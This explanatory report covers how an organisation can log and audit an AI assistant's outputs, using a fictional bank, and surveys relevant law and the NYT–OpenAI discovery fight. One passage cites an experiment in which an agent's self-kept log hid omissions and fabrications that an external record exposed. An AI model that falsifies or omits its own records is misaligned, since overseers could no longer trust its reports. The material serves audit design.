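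Bindschaedler and colleagues also estimated the cost of recording hashes on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls. Recording one hash for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the bank's volume, 100 answers take about 40 minutes, so an intruder could alter at most roughly 40 minutes of the log undetected. A bank that already has an outside auditor probably doesn't need a blockchain. The researchers consider one justified mainly when the parties to a dispute don't agree on whom to trust.

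### Saving the record before sending the answer

A crash can lose records without breaking the chain. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied a service that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. The service saves each decision to a chained log before replying, and returns an error if saving fails. Shaw ran it 70 times while causing crashes, network failures, full disks and other faults, and compared 155,946 requests with the log. Every decision that a client received was in the log exactly once.

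For comparison, Shaw set the database to report each record as saved slightly before writing it to disk. Crashes then lost seven decisions over five runs, at least one in each, and every chain still passed its check.

Saving the record first slows each decision. At low load, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision, and one customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second before delays became too long. The tests ran on one laptop, so results on other systems will differ, but the bank's average of one answer every 26 seconds is far below that limit.

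The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived too late. A record saved before the mortgage assistant's answer goes out would not prove that the customer received it, so the bank would need a second entry confirming delivery.

### Finding missing records

Sequence numbers are the simplest test of completeness. If the bank's web server numbers each question on arrival, a log that jumps from 58,213 to 58,215 has lost a record. The logging software can't assign the numbers itself, because a program that numbers records as it writes them leaves no gap when a write fails. The bank should also store the last number issued somewhere other than the log, or it won't notice if the end of the log is missing.

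Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated losses to test how well gaps in the numbering could estimate the true total. The 95% interval contained the true total in 94% of trials when records disappeared one at a time, in none when they disappeared in blocks of 12, and in almost none when 5% of actions bypassed the counter.

An independent count can catch some of these cases. Suppose the bank's log for May shows 240,000 model calls and the supplier's bill shows 243,000. (These figures are invented, like the bank's others.) Engineers' tests on the same account explain 2,200 of the extra calls and automatic retries another 700, which leaves 100 to investigate. If the supplier bills only by the token, the bank can compare token totals instead. Giving the live assistant its own account would remove most of the harmless differences. The bank doesn't call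 the model when it reuses a stored answer, so the bill can't reveal whether the log is missing a record of that reply. The bank should therefore also compare its log with the web server's count of replies.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that an auditor needs a record that the audited party does not write, and should compare it with the party's own log. Entries found only in the outside record suggest omissions, and entries found only in the party's log suggest fabrications. The paper cites an experiment by Dai and others in which a hash chain kept by an agent's own software exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, because the chain protects whatever the software writes, true or false. A log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

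A mismatch between records may not show who was at fault. In Zhao's teaching example, an agent's signed log contains three emails but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account, so the auditor should report the question as undecided and name the record that would resolve it. Records can also exist but lack the detail an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows a database call without the query or the result.

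If two logs each miss some records, their overlap can be used to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose the output log has 99,000 of May's answers, the web server's log has 98,000, and 97,020 are in both. If the losses are independent, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{99{,}000 \times 98{,}000}{97{,}020} = 100{,}000$$

The two logs together contain 99,980 different answers, so an estimated 20 are missing from both. But if a power cut had kept another 500 answers out of both logs, none of these figures would change, and the estimate would be 500 too low.

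Theodoro tested a version of this method on a live system by repeatedly stopping the programs that forwarded its logs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs were excluded because of data problems, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. Besides two ordinary logs, the method relied on a record of what the actions had changed, such as edited files or sent messages. Without that record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, raising losses by a fifth for actions that left no such trace cut the success rate to 19%, and nothing in the result showed that it was unreliable. An auditor should therefore use such an estimate only after checking how the logs could fail together.

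### Why a stored question is not enough

The bank cannot store only the question and settings and rerun the model when someone complains, because the same question can get different answers. Storing the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, would not help either. *CoRun* (2026) notes that the same prompt, settings and seed can still produce different tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed fixes the draws but not the batch effects described earlier.

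Thinking Machines demonstrated a remedy, arithmetic whose results don't depend on batch size, but it can slow every request on a server. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), the output of a server handling 11 requests fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second, when just one of them needed a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at normal speed, then checking it and redoing any part that fails. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers. *CoRun* instead uses padding and scheduling, on the grounds that full independence from the batch is stricter than necessary.

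These methods make exact repetition more practical, but the supplier has to use one when it first produces the answer and still have the same model months later. The bank therefore has to store the answer rather than rely on regenerating it. If the bank ran its own model with one of these methods, an auditor could also rerun a sample of stored questions. An answer that didn't match would suggest that someone had altered the record before it entered the chain.

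### Deleting content without breaking the chain

The bank may have to delete a conversation at the customer's request or after a set time. Removing a record from an ordinary hash chain would look like tampering. The bank can avoid this by encrypting the conversation and chaining only a hash of the encrypted version. To delete the conversation, it destroys the key and adds an entry to the chain to record the deletion. The chain still passes its check because none of the hashes has changed. Schneier and Kelsey's design already hashed encrypted entries, so that someone could check the chain without reading them.

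The bank should also delete the encrypted text where it can. Destroying the key makes copies that are hard to remove, such as those in backups, unreadable, but only if no copy of the key survives. *aiAuthZ* clears old encrypted content in this way and keeps a record that each decision was made and what its outcome was.

Hashing the encrypted text is safer than hashing the original. If a record contains only a salary, someone who has the hash of the original can find the salary by hashing every plausible value until one matches, which takes a computer about a second. The request and response hashes in the software by Ojewale and colleagues have this weakness for short texts.

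The *Agent Flight Recorder* derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch. Destroying one event's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. A separate random key for each conversation would avoid this problem.

Destroying a key may not count as deletion under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps data and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. The closest official guidance is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The board discusses encryption and keyed hashes as ways to reduce the risks of putting personal data on a blockchain, but warns that security measures are not full guarantees. The guidelines only partly cover chains that a single organisation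 creates and controls, so they apply to the bank's log mostly by analogy.

One concern in the guidelines, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, is that after the key is gone, the text stays unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, calls the guidelines a missed opportunity to clarify when encryption or hashing makes data effectively anonymous, particularly after a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. If the bank deletes the encrypted text as well as the key, only a hash and the record's metadata remain. The conversation identifier and times could still point to a customer, so the bank would be safer treating what remains as personal data.

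## Legal duties to log, and limits on keeping personal data

The bank's duty to keep output records depends on where it operates and what its assistant does. In the EU, the main logging duty applies only to AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Data-protection law covers any record that can be linked to a person, and it limits what the bank may keep and for how long.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

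High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider to monitor the system after release
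- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The March release, which added an instruction for the mortgage assistant to answer even if a lookup failed, might qualify.

Other articles cover storage, monitoring and incidents. The table draws on the AI Act and on *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers.

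| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build automatic logging into the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after release |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

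Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report one within 15 days of learning of it. A single unsuitable mortgage would probably not qualify, but evidence that the assistant steered one ethnic group towards worse loans might. The provider must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find.

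Article 12 lists specific log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The article prescribes no fields for assistants in general, so it does not require a confidence score or an escalation flag.

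The bank might still need to log both the confidence score and the flag. According to aai-institute, a provider should use its own risk assessment to decide what to log. If the bank relies on a confidence threshold to stop bad advice, one of the system's risks is that the threshold could fail, and the bank could hardly detect that without both records.

These duties have not started. Article 12 of the amended AI Act takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Systems already in service when the duties start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but a bank that keeps updating its assistant could not rely on this exemption for long.

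### The bank as provider and deployer

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, the Act's word for an operator, uses an AI system under its own authority. The provider is not always the model supplier.

The bank in the scenario is both provider and deployer because it built its assistant on a bought model and released it under its own name. If the assistant were high-risk, all five articles would apply to the bank. The model supplier has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. If the bank had bought a finished mortgage assistant from a software company and run it unchanged under that company's name, the software company would be the provider and the bank only the deployer.

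### When a mortgage assistant is high-risk

Annex III covers uses in areas such as recruitment, education, policing and access to essential services. One entry covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud. Most assistants are not used for anything on the list. A chatbot that gives opening hours or drafts emails is not high-risk, however many people use it.

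If the mortgage assistant only explained products, it would not be high-risk either. The bank would have to make clear to customers that they were talking to an AI system, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 would not apply.

If the assistant assessed whether an applicant could repay a loan, it would be high-risk. Leaving the final decision to a loan officer would probably not change this, because the entry covers evaluating creditworthiness, not just approving loans. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people. Automatically assessing someone's finances from their personal data is profiling.

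The assistant in the scenario falls between these two cases because it estimates what a customer can afford. Multiplying a salary by a published figure, as many online calculators do, arguably just provides information. Applying the bank's own lending rules to a customer's income is much closer to a credit assessment. Treating the assistant as high-risk or removing the affordability tool would be safer. A provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk has to document its reasons.

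### How long six months lasts

The six-month minimum would have been enough for the July complaint, because the bank could not have deleted the March record before 12 September. A customer who learned of the problem in October would have been too late to rely on it.

Article 19 sets six months as the minimum, but it requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and a mortgage can last for decades. Banks must also keep these logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, which often sets longer periods.

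Data-protection law can also change how long logs must be kept. The six months in Article 19 apply "unless provided otherwise", in particular by EU data-protection law. This wording seems to allow a shorter period as well as a longer one, although according to the guide from aai-institute, the Act requires whichever period is longer. A bank that wanted to delete logs earlier would need legal advice first.

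### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 12. Its logging duties come mostly from industry-specific rules, many of which predate chatbots.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report only suggests that brokerage firms store prompts and outputs, but an older Securities and Exchange Commission rule, Rule 17a-4, requires brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years. A broker's chatbot that answers customers can therefore create records that the firm must keep. The rule was not written for AI, however, and does not require firms to record a model version or a confidence score.

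Regulation B, a fair-lending rule, generally requires mortgage lenders to keep an application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. A conversation with the assistant would fall under this rule if the lender used it to evaluate an application, but probably not if the customer was only comparing products.

The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Such a log might show when an assistant opened a patient's file, but the rule does not require it to include the assistant's answer to the patient or the confidence level of that answer.

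State laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, come closest to requiring operators to record escalations. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to report annually from July 2027 how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The report must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and it may not contain personal information. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for making such referrals but does not require an annual count.

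California's law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the mortgage assistant. Operators it does cover need an escalation field that records when the software displayed a referral. A field that records only when a classifier detected a crisis would overcount referrals if the message failed to appear.

### Minimisation, access and erasure

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, applies to the assistant whether or not it is high-risk. Under its principle of data minimisation, the bank may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose lasts. The bank can easily justify storing a response time, but it would find it harder to justify storing for ten years a message in which a customer explains that she needs a smaller house because of a divorce.

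Customers can ask for a copy of their data, and the bank normally has a month to reply. The bank must therefore be able to find every record about one person, including those in the separate content store. The copy would include the transcript and perhaps the underwriter's verdict. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers were the candidate's personal data. The underwriter's verdict is less clearly the customer's personal data because it concerns the assistant's answer, but it also reflects the customer's income and risk.

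Customers can also ask the bank to erase their data. The bank can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty or to defend a legal claim, so the customer who complained in July could not force it to erase the March record during the dispute. That exception would not let the bank keep every conversation forever in case one led to a lawsuit.

### Why metadata can identify a person

Deleting the text does not make the remaining fields anonymous. The bank's 100,000 answers a month amount to about 2.3 a minute. Suppose that each record shows whether the customer is self-employed, as 14% are, and that an employee knows a self-employed neighbour used the assistant at 10:22 on a certain day. If traffic were even, the chance that no other self-employed customer got an answer in that minute would be

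$$e^{-2.3 \times 0.14} \approx 72\%$$

In most cases, the employee would find only the neighbour's record, and could read that the assistant had run an affordability check and that an underwriter had found the advice unsuitable. With three times the traffic, the chance of finding only that record would still be about 38%. Rounding the times to the nearest hour would hide the neighbour much better, but an investigator could no longer tell that the March answer came 42 minutes after an untested release.

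Removing names from the text is not enough either. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of the users. OpenAI (2025) cited this episode in a court filing against the Times.

### The New York Times case against OpenAI

The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers later joined the litigation. They allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces parts of them for users. OpenAI argues that the training is fair use, which US copyright law permits. OpenAI's output logs are important evidence because they could be used to measure how often ChatGPT repeats the publishers' text.

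In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting chats. The magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, at first refused to make the company keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. In her *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would do this voluntarily, and directed it to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

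OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and forced the company to break its promise to delete such data within 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

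Auditors have the same problem whenever users can delete records. Suppose the bank's customers delete 5% of their conversations, usually after a bad experience, and 20% of the answers in them were wrong, compared with 4.2% of the rest. The true error rate is 5%, but an auditor would measure 4.2%, and a larger sample of the surviving records would not correct the estimate.

The order also affected people with no connection to the case. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says it covered most consumer accounts, as well as businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface without a zero-retention agreement. If the bank had been one of those businesses, OpenAI would have had to keep the mortgage questions that the bank's customers asked.

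OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

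### The 20 million chats

OpenAI and the publishers next disagreed about which chats the publishers could see. OpenAI compresses old conversations, which leaves only a little metadata, such as the date, searchable. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million, which they picked from a list of metadata.

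OpenAI then wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. It noted that the publishers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The rest might include letters to partners or questions about immigration status, and OpenAI argued that removing names would not fully protect the users.

The publishers wanted the whole sample. They argued that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy and that having everything would be more convenient for their experts. Asking for everything also has a good statistical basis, because a keyword search can miss an answer that repeats an article without naming the newspaper, and measuring the search's recall would require reading some of the chats it did not return.

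Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs in November 2025, with identifying details removed. She found that the company had not explained why removing those details and the court's confidentiality order were inadequate. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

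In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A sample of later logs could not show how ChatGPT behaved without the filter. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that Wang also found an OpenAI witness had not prepared properly for questioning.

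The publishers asked for sanctions in July (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the chats they had selected, and redacted the sample so heavily that it was "unusable". They also say that the company told the court it could not search its logs for specific content, although it had already searched them for the publishers' articles. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that the logs show substantial copying, and to tell the jury so.

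OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case". MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent producing evidence.

The sanctions motion still appears to be pending, so these allegations remain unproven. The central question of fair use was also undecided on 2 November, when Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which can settle claims without a trial.

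### What each safeguard costs an auditor

The bank can protect its customers in several ways, each of which takes something away from an auditor.

| Safeguard | Benefit to customers | Cost to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores for content and metadata | Fewer people can read conversations | Needs permission for both stores, and a working link between them |
| Redaction | Reviewers see fewer private details | May lose the facts needed to judge an answer |
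| Short retention with legal holds | Old conversations disappear | Cannot examine anything deleted before the hold |
| Zero-retention contract | The supplier keeps no conversations | Has no supplier's copy to compare with the bank's |

Separate stores hinder an auditor the least, because the evidence still exists. Redaction can remove more useful evidence than it seems to. Suppose a customer asks whether a salary of 52,000 will support a loan of a certain size. If software replaced both numbers with "[amount]", no underwriter could tell whether the assistant answered correctly. Replacing 52,000 with "50,000 to 55,000" would usually preserve enough to judge the advice, though not in cases close to a lending limit.

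A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may be relevant to a dispute. It cannot recover records already deleted, so if the bank deleted conversations after 30 days, a hold placed in July would come three months too late to save the March answer. The bank also needs software that can limit a hold to the relevant records. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product line. If the bank can only switch deletion off for everyone, it may have to keep 100,000 conversations a month to preserve one.

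Under a zero-retention contract, the supplier never logs the bank's inputs and outputs, so the bank's copy is the only one. An auditor could probably compare the number of calls with the supplier's bill, but could not get a record of what the assistant said from the supplier.

The bank could reduce these losses by reviewing early. If underwriters checked a random sample of answers within the first month, the bank could store their verdicts with the structured records, keep the conversations for perhaps a year, and suspend deletion of any that led to a complaint. It would still have the error rates after deleting the other conversations, but a second underwriter could no longer check a disputed verdict against the deleted text.
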